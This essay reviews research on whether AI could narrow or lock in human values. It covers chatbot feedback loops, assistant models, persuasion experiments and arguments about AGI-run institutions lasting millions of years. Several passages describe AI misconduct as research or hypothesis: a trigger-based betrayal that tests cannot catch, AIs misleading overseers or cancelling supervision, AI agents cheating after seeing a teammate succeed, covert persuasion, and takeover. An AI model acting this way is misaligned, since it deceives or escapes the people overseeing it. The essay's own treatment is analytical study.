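Take 100 people and one AI, so that N = 101, with trust of 0.1 each way. If each person has one unit of evidence, the AI counts a tenth of each unit and ends up with 10. Each person then counts a tenth of the AI's 10 and gets 1 back. The evidence returns exactly as strong as it left, so this group is at the threshold. Small changes in trust make an enormous difference over many rounds:

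| Trust each way | Strength after one round trip | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | about 13,800 |

A round trip takes two steps, so after fifty round trips each person has taken only about a hundred measurements. When trust is 0.11, the echo of the group's first evidence far outweighs those measurements, and new observations will not change anyone's mind.

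According to the main theorem, the group has no chance of converging to the truth above the threshold and is certain to converge below it. As printed, the theorem is about the private belief, which must be a slip, because the average of more and more independent measurements approaches the truth whatever an AI tells people. The proof in the appendix is about the aggregate belief, and the theorem makes sense when read that way.

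A group with no chance of converging to the truth can still end up close to it. The group freezes on a weighted average of its early measurements, and averaging across a hundred people cancels most of their independent errors. With trust of 0.11, their final belief would typically be off by only about 3% of the error in a single measurement. The error would be much larger if everyone's early measurements shared a bias. The group also couldn't respond if the right answer changed later. For values, this inability to respond is the greater worry, but the model doesn't cover it because it keeps the right answer fixed.

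In this model, lock-in also lasts only as long as the trust does. Suppose that after those fifty round trips, trust between people and the AI fell slightly, to 0.09 each way. The echo would then shrink by 19% per round trip. After about 45 more round trips it would be back to its original strength, and new evidence would start to count again.

If the AI treats each user as a separate witness and adds up their confidence, trust of just 0.001 each way would reach the threshold with a million users, and popular chatbots might be far beyond it. If it instead gave all its users a combined weight of 1, as it would by averaging their views, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ > 1. People would then have to trust the AI more than themselves, however many of them there were. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, and nobody has measured either kind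 of trust for a real chatbot.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people discussing topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority whom they consulted. The prompts described this authority as an expert, but it got its opinions from the group.

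Another model rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, the agents discussed whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis. They began in two camps, with an average rating near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. On all four topics, the group finished near one end of the scale.

The instructions probably caused some of this, because they gave agents little chance to express mixed feelings. Agents had to state their belief in fewer than ten words and take an unambiguous stance, and they were not allowed to call the issue complex.

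The simulation also lacked a comparison with agents that did not interact. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 25 agents, four contested topics and three small open models. Agents that saw only their own earlier replies lost 44% of the variance in their opinions over ten rounds. In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone, so interaction narrowed opinion further. But much of the narrowing happened without interaction, and the same may be true of the 100 simulated Redditors.

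Such agents are also a doubtful substitute for people. *More Is Not More* (2026) cites research in which language-model agents sought consensus by default. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of humans and AIs balanced creativity and diversity better. Real users may be more stubborn than simulated ones, or more varied in what they bring to a conversation.

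### What people typed into ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They used AI to pick out the concepts in each conversation and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts close together. A set of messages counted as diverse if two concepts chosen from it at random tended to be far apart. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

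If the loop existed, they reasoned, diversity should fall over time. The trend should also turn downwards whenever a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. The main results were mixed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over time in GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time in GPT-3.5 conversations | Diversity rose |
| Change of trend at each of three model updates | Downwards all three times |
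| Effect of updates on the heaviest users, followed individually | Downwards, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

Other measures of diversity gave similar but less consistent results. On one of them, the trend turned upwards after an update to GPT-3.5, though this could have been chance (p = 0.06). The effect on individual heavy users was negative in all six versions of the test but statistically significant in only two. Among light users, those who used the chatbot more tended to raise a wider range of concepts. Qiu and colleagues suggest this may be because people who found it unhelpful stopped using it.

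The downward turns at the updates are the most interesting finding, because few other influences would change on the same dates. But there were only three dates, and a new version can change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't yet certain what caused the drops.

The range of concepts people mention can also narrow without their opinions becoming more alike. Someone who asks for arguments for abortion and someone who asks for arguments against it both mention abortion. If a whole country started arguing about one election, diversity by this measure could fall while people's opinions moved further apart.

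One half of the loop has better evidence. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes controlled studies in which generative AI improved the quality or novelty of individual people's work but made different people's work more alike. According to the paper, no one has yet studied the full loop, in which this more uniform work trains the next generation of AI.

### Feedback can also push models apart

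The loop described so far involves one AI, but people choose between competing models, and their politics influence the choice. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

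Törnberg and colleagues then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. After training, the paired models chose different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions that divide the two parties, depending on the model family. With gentler training, the figure was 3% to 4% in the two families tested. In a separate test with a very small model, completely mixing the two audiences reduced the difference from 31.9% to 3.8%.

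Real audiences are less sharply divided than these, and companies can mix or filter their feedback. Still, the experiment shows that a loop between people and AI needn't end in agreement, and it could harden two camps instead. Together, the camps might hold far fewer values than people once did, which could still be a form of lock-in. But each camp would give the other an example of people living by different values, and people could change sides.

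### An assistant that remembers your old values

A personal assistant could also hold people back without making them more alike. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model a population in which everyone has an assistant that gradually learns what its user values. In the model, the world also changes, and so do the values that would serve people best.

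Let *V* be a user's values, *M* the assistant's picture of those values, and *E* the values that suit current conditions. The full model also has random exploration and influence from friends. Without these, the changes at each step are:

change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Here *w* (w_learn in the paper) is how quickly users learn from the world, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues call α the "alignment strength", which determines how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards the values it has on record.

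If the world changes at a constant speed, users end up changing at the same speed, but late:

lag in steps = (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

Multiplying the lag by the speed of change gives the distance between people's values and the ones that would suit them. With λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the equations give these results:

| α | Steady lag | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
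| 0 | 20 steps | 14 |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 80 |

The long lag in the last row comes from two delays that add up. The assistant's picture of its user is always 10 steps behind, so with α = 0.5 it pulls the user back by five steps' worth of change at every step. To move forward by one step's worth, the user needs a pull of six from the world. Because *w* is only 0.05, the world pulls that hard only when the user is 120 steps behind it.

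An assistant that learns faster adds less lag. If λ were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the lag at α = 0.5 would fall from 120 steps to 40. However fast the assistant learned, the lag would never fall below the 20 steps that users need without an assistant, because the assistant can only learn what its user valued a moment ago.

### Trapped, or only slow?

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in conditions and recorded how long people took to regain 90% of their previous utility, the model's measure of how well people do. After a moderate shock, recovery took longer the higher α was. In simulations that varied both α and λ, recovery was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

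After an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. People in the model stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, but these assistants still matched their users very closely because both were out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

The paper describes the population with α = 0.5 as trapped in a persistent state, but the simulation ended only 120 steps after the shock. By the equations above, with the same λ and *w*, about 37% of the original gap would remain then, and about 2% after 500 steps. A theorem in the paper's appendix proves that the effects of a shock always die away in the basic model, for any positive settings. The model therefore predicts a possibly long delay rather than permanent lock-in.

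The delay is more serious if society's norms depend on what people currently value. An extension of the model has institutions follow public opinion, so people who change slowly also slow the conditions they are adapting to. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05 per step, norms move at half the speed of the outside changes driving them when α is zero, and at a seventh of that speed when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", though even in this version change never stops altogether.

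How long this would take in real life is unknown, because the model doesn't specify the length of a step. A lag of 120 steps would hardly matter if each step were a day, but it would last ten years if each were a month. The simulated people also never die or have children, so the model leaves out the replacement of one generation by the next, which is one of the main ways values change.

### What "alignment strength" assumes

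In this model, "alignment strength" means an influence that always pulls people towards their own past values, which is narrower than alignment in the ordinary sense. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their term isn't standard and that this could be called a type of AI influence instead.

They prove that any increase in α makes people worse off in a steadily changing world. This follows almost directly from how they define α, since people who need to move forward can't benefit from a pull backwards. If an assistant instead used its influence to explain how conditions had changed, and so pulled its user towards *E* with a strength of 0.05, the lag would fall from 20 steps to 10. Such an assistant could be just as well aligned in the ordinary sense, and many users would prefer it.

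So the result is a warning about one kind of assistant, which learns what its user has liked and keeps providing it. In another version of the model, a flattering assistant hides how outdated its picture of the user has become, and people rely on it for longer.

The model also rests on the assumption that *E* is where people ought to be. If conditions rewarded cruelty, crueller people would count as better adapted. Tomašev and colleagues accept that stronger ties to past values might then protect people. This matters for value erosion because a society under competitive pressure to give up leisure or kindness would do so more slowly if everyone had an assistant that kept reminding them what they used to care about. But if α can only delay the loss of those values, it can't preserve them permanently.

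### How far can chatbots move people?

Nobody has directly measured α or the two kinds of trust in Qiu and colleagues' model. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

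AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for debaters, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. In a separate test, AI was about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some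 of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| What people experienced | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| One persuasive AI conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, measured immediately | 12.9 points out of 100 |
| The same people 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points |
| One openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' study | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion in Velez and colleagues' study | 0.034 standard deviations |

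Velez and colleagues also estimated how these changes would affect a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The open conversation would shift the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The covert campaign failed partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people targeted had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% had still seen no mention by the end. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded than those with few, even though the chatbot tried to persuade them in more than twice as many conversations. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less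 willing to keep using it.

These results don't give us a value for α, which measures a pull back towards opinions people already hold. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against people's existing opinions, and the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study argued for a set position whatever the participant thought. Confirming what somebody thinks may be much easier than changing it, and people may be less likely to notice. To estimate α, researchers would have to follow people whose views were already changing and see whether an assistant that remembered their old views slowed the change.

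Neither team retrained its AI on the people it had persuaded, so the experiments don't test λ₁, the AI's trust in its users. They do suggest that users' trust in the AI is unlikely to stay constant if it pushes them hard enough for them to notice. Most of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had gone within months, so an AI would probably have to keep influencing people to keep their views fixed.

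### From narrower opinions to lock-in

A narrowing of opinion is lock-in only if it is very unlikely to reverse. There is some evidence that AI makes people's work more alike, and weak evidence that it narrows the concepts they raise, but there is no evidence that people can't leave the narrower range. They can still change chatbots, learn from their own lives and argue with their children, and companies often replace their models within months.

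Two extensions of the DeepMind model show what it would take to remove these ways out. In one, the assistant filters what its user learns about the world and replaces part of it with a reflection of the user's own past values. With α = 0.1, the lag rises from 40 steps without a filter to 90 when half of what the user learns comes through it, and to 490 when nine-tenths does. As the share approaches 100%, the lag grows without limit, so someone who learned about the world only in this way would be stuck.

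In the other extension, developers give every assistant the same fixed values, and each assistant combines these with what it learns about its user. Suppose two communities live in different conditions, so that values of +1 suit one and −1 suit the other. If the developers' values are at 0, α and λ are both 0.1, and the assistants give the developers' values as much weight as their users', each community ends up halfway between the values that suit it and the developers' values, and stays there however long people have to adapt. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a related danger, in which an AI with a fixed bias edits the messages people send one another and the network amplifies that bias.

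Neither extension describes present-day chatbots well, since people have many other sources of information and developers revise the values they give their models. Assistants that kept learning would also weaken the fixed pull, but they would bring other problems. For the effect to become permanent, somebody would have to keep the same values in the AI for generations and prevent people from switching to another. That would take much more power than a popular chatbot gives its owner today.

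## Could AI make a set of values last for millions of years?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, first published in October 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, provided that most of the strongest countries backed its creation and gave it the means to defend itself. They say much less about how likely this is than about whether it is feasible, and they allow that hardly anyone may want an institution whose goals they couldn't later change.

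### Why regimes have ended

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without fighting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders. None has ever existed, but this is weak evidence that none ever will, because until recently nobody had the technology to run one.

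Leaders also die, and their successors want different things. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Both could be right, because a coup or a war would soon remove most dictators anyway, while a ruling party can outlive several leaders and change a little with each. AI systems wouldn't age, and an AI ruler with copies in many places would be hard to assassinate.

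New technology has upset old values too, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such disruption would stop at technological maturity. It might stop earlier if one coalition were so far ahead, and had so many loyal AIs, that no single invention could let a rival overtake it.

Most successful rebellions have needed the people who keep the state running to help, or at least to stand aside, as Iran's army did when it declared itself neutral in 1979. AI soldiers, police and engineers that shared the institution's goals would have no reason to change sides. Everyone else could still resist, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme measure, assigning a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion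 a year, some seven times world economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. Two more decades at that rate would bring the annual cost below $20 trillion, and the economy might be far larger by then.

The three doubt that rulers would need to go so far. Rulers would probably only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for an empty part of space where they could do either.

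### Keeping a mind instead of a text

Founders have long used written texts to bind their successors, but once the founders die, no one can ask them how a text applies to a new case. We can't find out, for example, what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store a mind and consult it. This might be an emulation, which is a working digital copy of a particular person's brain, or a new AI that had spent a long time going through difficult cases with the founders until it understood what they meant.

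MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use this to preserve a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then put that AGI in charge of the robots and AIs that do the policing and fighting. As those AIs learned new things and changed, the power could reload the original AGI to check that they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret what they wrote.

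The plan requires aligned AI, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the founders would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do, partly because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could also forbid everyone else's AI, so it could use slow and expensive methods to check its own. And small errors might not matter. For example, an AI that enforced a ban on certain weapons wouldn't have to agree with its makers about every borderline case, as long as it stopped the obvious violations. The three expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world if people fail to solve even this version, so failure wouldn't leave the future undecided either.

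### How many copies does it take?

Stored data decays, but an institution can keep several copies and compare them. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between one repair and the next, and that the failures are independent. At every repair, the institution resets all the copies to whatever the majority say. With three copies, the majority is wrong if two or three of them have failed:

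chance of failure = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 3 in 10,000. Five copies bring it down to 1 in 100,000, which sounds safe until one remembers how many repairs there are in a million years. With one repair a month, there would be 12 million:

| Copies | Chance that the majority fails between repairs | Chance of at least one such failure in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | practically certain |
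| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | practically certain |
| 7 | 3.4 in 10 million | 98% |
| 9 | 1.2 in 100 million | 14% |
| 11 | 4.4 in 10 billion | 0.5% |

Each extra pair of copies makes a failure roughly 30 times less likely, so lasting much longer takes only a few more copies. With fifteen copies, the chance of failure over a billion years would be less than 1%.

Real computer memory is much more reliable than this. Finnveden estimated that keeping a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years, with less than a 1% chance of error, would take about 25 times the original storage, with five copies of every bit, compared daily, at each of five sites. An institution could easily afford that for the minds of a few decision-makers, though not for everything it ever recorded. It would also have to supply electricity and replace old hardware the whole time.

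The sites need to be far apart, because an earthquake or a fire could destroy every copy in one building. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation for good this century. If the risk stayed the same every century, the chance of this happening within a million years would be about 63%. But the worst asteroids and volcanic eruptions are deadly mainly because their dust blocks out the sun for years and kills plants. AIs running on nuclear power could keep operating until the dust cleared, and viruses that infect humans couldn't infect them.

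### A mind that goes on learning

Error correction makes sure that a program runs as written, but it can't prevent changes that come from running the program correctly. An AI that governs a changing world has to keep learning. If its values are tangled up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be, a new experience could alter them without any stored data being corrupted. The concepts behind the values might shift too. An AI told to protect democracy would go wrong if it slowly came to mean something else by the word.

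Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways of dealing with this. The institution could frequently reset AIs that do routine work to a state it has already tested. AIs doing research would need to keep what they learn, so copies of them that had learned less would supervise them and have to approve each new design. For an important decision, the institution could run several copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different way, and let them discuss it and vote. If their answers depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, something besides the original values would be affecting the decision.

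Majority votes work well against random drift. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of drifting before a vote, the figures in the table apply to judgements as well as to data. Tests in simulated emergencies could catch other kinds of drift, but some situations can't be simulated. Suppose an AI intends to betray the institution only when it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. It can check them by multiplying, but if its testers can't find them, no test will trigger the betrayal. The three propose closer supervision whenever something unprecedented happens, along with tools for reading an AI's thoughts directly.

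An institution could also refuse to think about anything that might change its values. It could train simple AIs to recognise dangerous arguments and keep everyone else away from them, or it could stop philosophy altogether. In the most extreme case, it would also halt technological and social change so that no new dilemmas came up. But if it halted technology before it could leave Earth, it would die out when the sun makes the planet uninhabitable in one or two billion years.

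Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that careful moral thinking might lead everyone to much the same conclusions, wherever they started. If it does, only an institution that refuses to reflect can preserve whatever values it starts with.

They also acknowledge that constantly resetting minds might be a moral catastrophe if those minds can suffer. This would give a decent government a reason not to reset them, but it wouldn't make a ruthless government less stable.

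### How sure are they?

The three are confident that AGI could preserve detailed values without loss and that a dominant institution could protect itself from disasters and rebels. They are less certain that the institution's AIs would stay loyal. They know of no convincing objection, but they can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift.

They are most confident about a society lasting millions of years on Earth, because it could simply stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and put the probability at no less than 20%.

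Aliens are the main exception because they might already be stronger than the institution when the two first meet. According to the models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider best, that meeting is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut each cluster of galaxies off from the rest. An institution that controlled its whole cluster by then could not meet any aliens after that, though it would eventually run out of usable energy.

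### Other ways for values to persist

MacAskill thinks values could last even without an institution designed to preserve them. If people could live indefinitely, the first generation to do so might hold power for as long as civilisation survives. Those who preferred to die could design successors who agreed with them.

This second possibility doesn't need a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, loving parents could end it by choosing their children's moral outlook.

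People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could have his brain altered so that no evidence would shake his faith, and a party member could do the same to prove her loyalty. MacAskill worries that the practice could spread well beyond fanatics, since people might face strong social pressure to make themselves incapable of holding views that most find repugnant.

Power might become concentrated among very few people. A world dictator could choose to reflect or to step down, but nobody could argue with him. MacAskill expects people who seize such power to be more sadistic and psychopathic than average. Settling space could have a similar effect without a dictator if star systems are much easier to hold than to seize, because whoever got them first could keep them. The method of allocating them would therefore matter a great deal. An auction would favour whoever was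 richest at the time, and a first-come rule would favour whoever had the most rockets.

In a comment on MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a reader argued more simply that values change largely because technology, the economy and the population change. After a burst of very rapid growth, the reader argued, all three will slow down, so values will change more slowly too. One advantage of this argument is that it doesn't rely on any particular invention. But it assumes that people rarely change their values just by arguing with one another, which is hard to reconcile with the hope for a long reflection.

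### From ten years to a million

A government could make its values last for millions of years by extending its rule in stages. MacAskill imagines a new world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use those years to secure their power for another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

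How well this works depends on how fast the risk falls:

- If the leaders face a 5% risk of losing power every ten years, their chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 0.6%.
- If they face a 5% risk in each period but the periods keep doubling, they need only 17 periods to pass a million years, and their chance of getting that far is about 42%.
- If the risk also halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

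So rulers have to keep getting better at holding on to power, and faster than any government has managed so far. MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to enable this. The same process could serve better purposes, and Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies it to short periods of reflection that make longer ones possible.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The expected variance would fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome and otherwise left the odds at 50–50. It would also fall by a third if this century were certain to move the odds to about 79–21, in one direction or the other. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than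 human extinction or an AI takeover. He doesn't derive the figure, so it is best read as a summary of how seriously he takes the mechanisms above.

### Would competition keep things moving?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called lock-in a weak point in his own series of essays about AI. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he accepted that technology could end ageing, natural disasters and disorder within a country. He was much less sure that it would end competition between societies, since governments made up of digital people could still attack one another.

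He suggested three ways competition might end. A country that developed advanced AI a few months before its rivals might gain the equivalent of several centuries of research, and so dominate them. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to respecting the borders. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI gives nearly the same list, though he is worried about the opposite danger, that competition will push the world in a direction almost nobody would choose. He argues that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could stop this. The conditions that would protect people from value erosion are therefore much the same as those that would let somebody impose values on purpose.

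Even if competition continues, the future may not be open. Karnofsky points out that constant military rivalry would favour whoever was most aggressive and hard-working, so the galaxy might fill with beings who do little except struggle for resources. Rulers would come and go, but values would stay within a narrow range. He also describes a third kind of future that remains unpredictable, and thinks people might have to deliberately protect it from the other two.

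### Groups of people who never die

Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can already outlive any human, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing it until it stops working well.

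These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the members of a firm or a nation do die or leave, and software doesn't have the goal of staying the same. Hanson was also writing before *AGI and Lock-in* was published, and *AGI and Lock-in* relies on resets and supervision as well as long life. But a group can change even if its members never do. Suppose three immortal blocs hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the power in a world council. Any two of them can outvote the third, so policy could swing back and forth for ever as the blocs changed partners. This government would be unstable, but it could still be a case of value lock-in, because every policy would come from the values of the same three blocs.

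Rivalry is a greater threat to a regime made up of copies of one person than to one made up of suitably designed AIs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy of a human brain would want its own happiness and might fight the others for it. MacAskill's imagined state staffed entirely by Stalins looks fragile for this reason. The real Stalin had many colleagues killed because he saw them as possible rivals, and each copy would know that the others were willing to do the same. AIs designed to care about an outcome in the world, whoever brings it about, would have less to fight over.

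Hanson also objects that MacAskill assumes somebody will take over the world. The book's only route to this, as he sees it, is an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill now gives this route more weight. He puts the chance that such rapid self-improvement begins within ten years at more than one in three, and argues that even a small lead can become decisive when growth keeps accelerating. Hanson also expects any ruler of Earth to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, which could stop values from lasting for ever but would still allow a lock-in a thousand times longer than the million years in question.

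### Would a permanent government decay?

Hanson also worries that a world government might rot. His *Will World Government Rot?* describes how large computer programs become harder to change as people add features, because parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Eventually people discard these programs and write new ones. Laws grow more tangled in a similar way, and old firms grow more slowly than young ones. Hanson cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

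Resetting AIs to their original state would remove some of this clutter. But much of the decay in software comes from changes in the world around it, and a restored AI would have to cope with those changes too. A society that had stopped inventing things would have fewer such changes, so stagnation again strengthens the case that values could stay stable.

Even if a world government did rot, its values might stay in force. Competitors replace a failing firm and neighbours invade a failing empire, but a world government would have neither, so it could become steadily poorer and less competent without being replaced. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admits that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that works well and has bad values. Governments as we know them seem to him too incompetent for this, but he thinks a better system for choosing policies could change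 that.

### Can all the copies fail together?

The calculation with eleven copies holds only if the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects every copy at once. Each copy still has a 1% chance of failing between repairs, but there is now a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them fail together, and adding more copies doesn't reduce it. With monthly repairs, the institution would suffer a total failure about once every 830 years on average.

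Keeping copies of data far apart and on varied hardware can make it extremely rare for them to fail together. Deliberate attacks are harder to rule out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because a world with centralised power might be open to hacks that a more divided world could contain.

Minds are a harder case than data. If a clever but mistaken argument can fool one copy of a mind, it can probably fool them all. Discussion could make this worse. In Vaid's experiments, described earlier, nearly all the AI agents cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, so the copies should at least vote once before they talk to each other. The institution could also use AIs with very different designs, which would be less likely to share a flaw. But they might interpret its goals differently, which could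 lead to the kind of rivalry that identical AIs were supposed to prevent.

Storing an untouched copy of the original mind would help only if somebody woke it up. AIs persuaded by a bad argument would think they had learned something, and see no need to consult an older version that hadn't. The institution would have to wake the copy on a fixed schedule and give it the power to overrule the others. It would also need a way to stop the AIs in charge from cancelling the schedule or misleading the copy about what had happened since it was last awake.

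The argument that values could last for millions of years is strong for stored information and for a society that is willing to stop learning. It is much weaker for a society that keeps exploring new ideas, because nobody has shown how to distinguish drift from honest changes of mind over such long periods. Founders who care about being right will want their institution to keep considering new arguments, so they will have to accept some risk that it drifts. Fanatics can avoid most of that risk by forbidding new arguments, so their values have a better chance of lasting a million years.

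## Could an aligned AI bring these forces under control?

The power to preserve a creed for a million years could also restrain competition. Bostrom (2005) argued in *What is a Singleton?* that all singletons would share a useful ability to solve global coordination problems. Alexander later proposed that a superintelligent AI should do this.

### The singleton and the Gardener

Bostrom lists four kinds of problem that a good singleton could prevent: arms races, a race to settle space in which colonists use up whatever resources they reach, extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive technology, and evolution towards a future without value. A singleton could prevent the last by "reshaping the fitness function", which means changing which kinds of agent prosper.

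In the earlier example, actors who grew by 3% a year slowly displaced those who grew by 2%. If a singleton took 0.97% of the faster type's holdings every year, both types would grow by 2% and neither would displace the other. This tax is small, but it would have to apply everywhere. If one region escaped it, the faster type would keep its advantage there and might eventually outgrow everyone else.

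Bostrom's singleton could be an AI, a government, or even a moral code that people keep because its followers favour one another. People might hardly notice a singleton that was a superintelligent machine, since it could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave them to pursue their own aims. Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a single AI might reach this position by improving fast enough to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

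Alexander's essay appeared in the same year and drew on the book. As Carlsmith recounts, Alexander describes a choice between central control, which risks another Stalin, and freedom from it, which leaves every multipolar trap in place. Alexander admits the problem is very hard, but by the end he chooses control and wants to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

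This Gardener would do far more than Bostrom's quiet enforcer, which needs only a list of things to prevent. The Gardener has to know what people value in enough detail to arrange the universe accordingly, which exposes it to the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. If its target left out something people care about, the Gardener might drive that thing towards zero more thoroughly than any company could.

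### The argument in six premises

The case for using an AI in this way depends on six claims:

1. The forces are harmful and would persist if nobody stopped them.
2. Stopping them requires reach over every serious competitor.
3. An AI could gain that reach and keep it.
4. People can give the AI good goals.
5. Those goals would survive as the AI grew and copied itself.
6. The AI would arrive before the damage was irreversible.

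The first premise is less certain than Alexander makes it sound. Multipolar traps are harmful by definition, but better ways of making agreements could end many of them. Locust-like agents are a serious threat only if burning resources gives them an advantage. Nobody knows how fast selection would change the values of digital minds. Still, there is a fair chance that at least one of these forces would do lasting damage, which is reason enough to look for a remedy.

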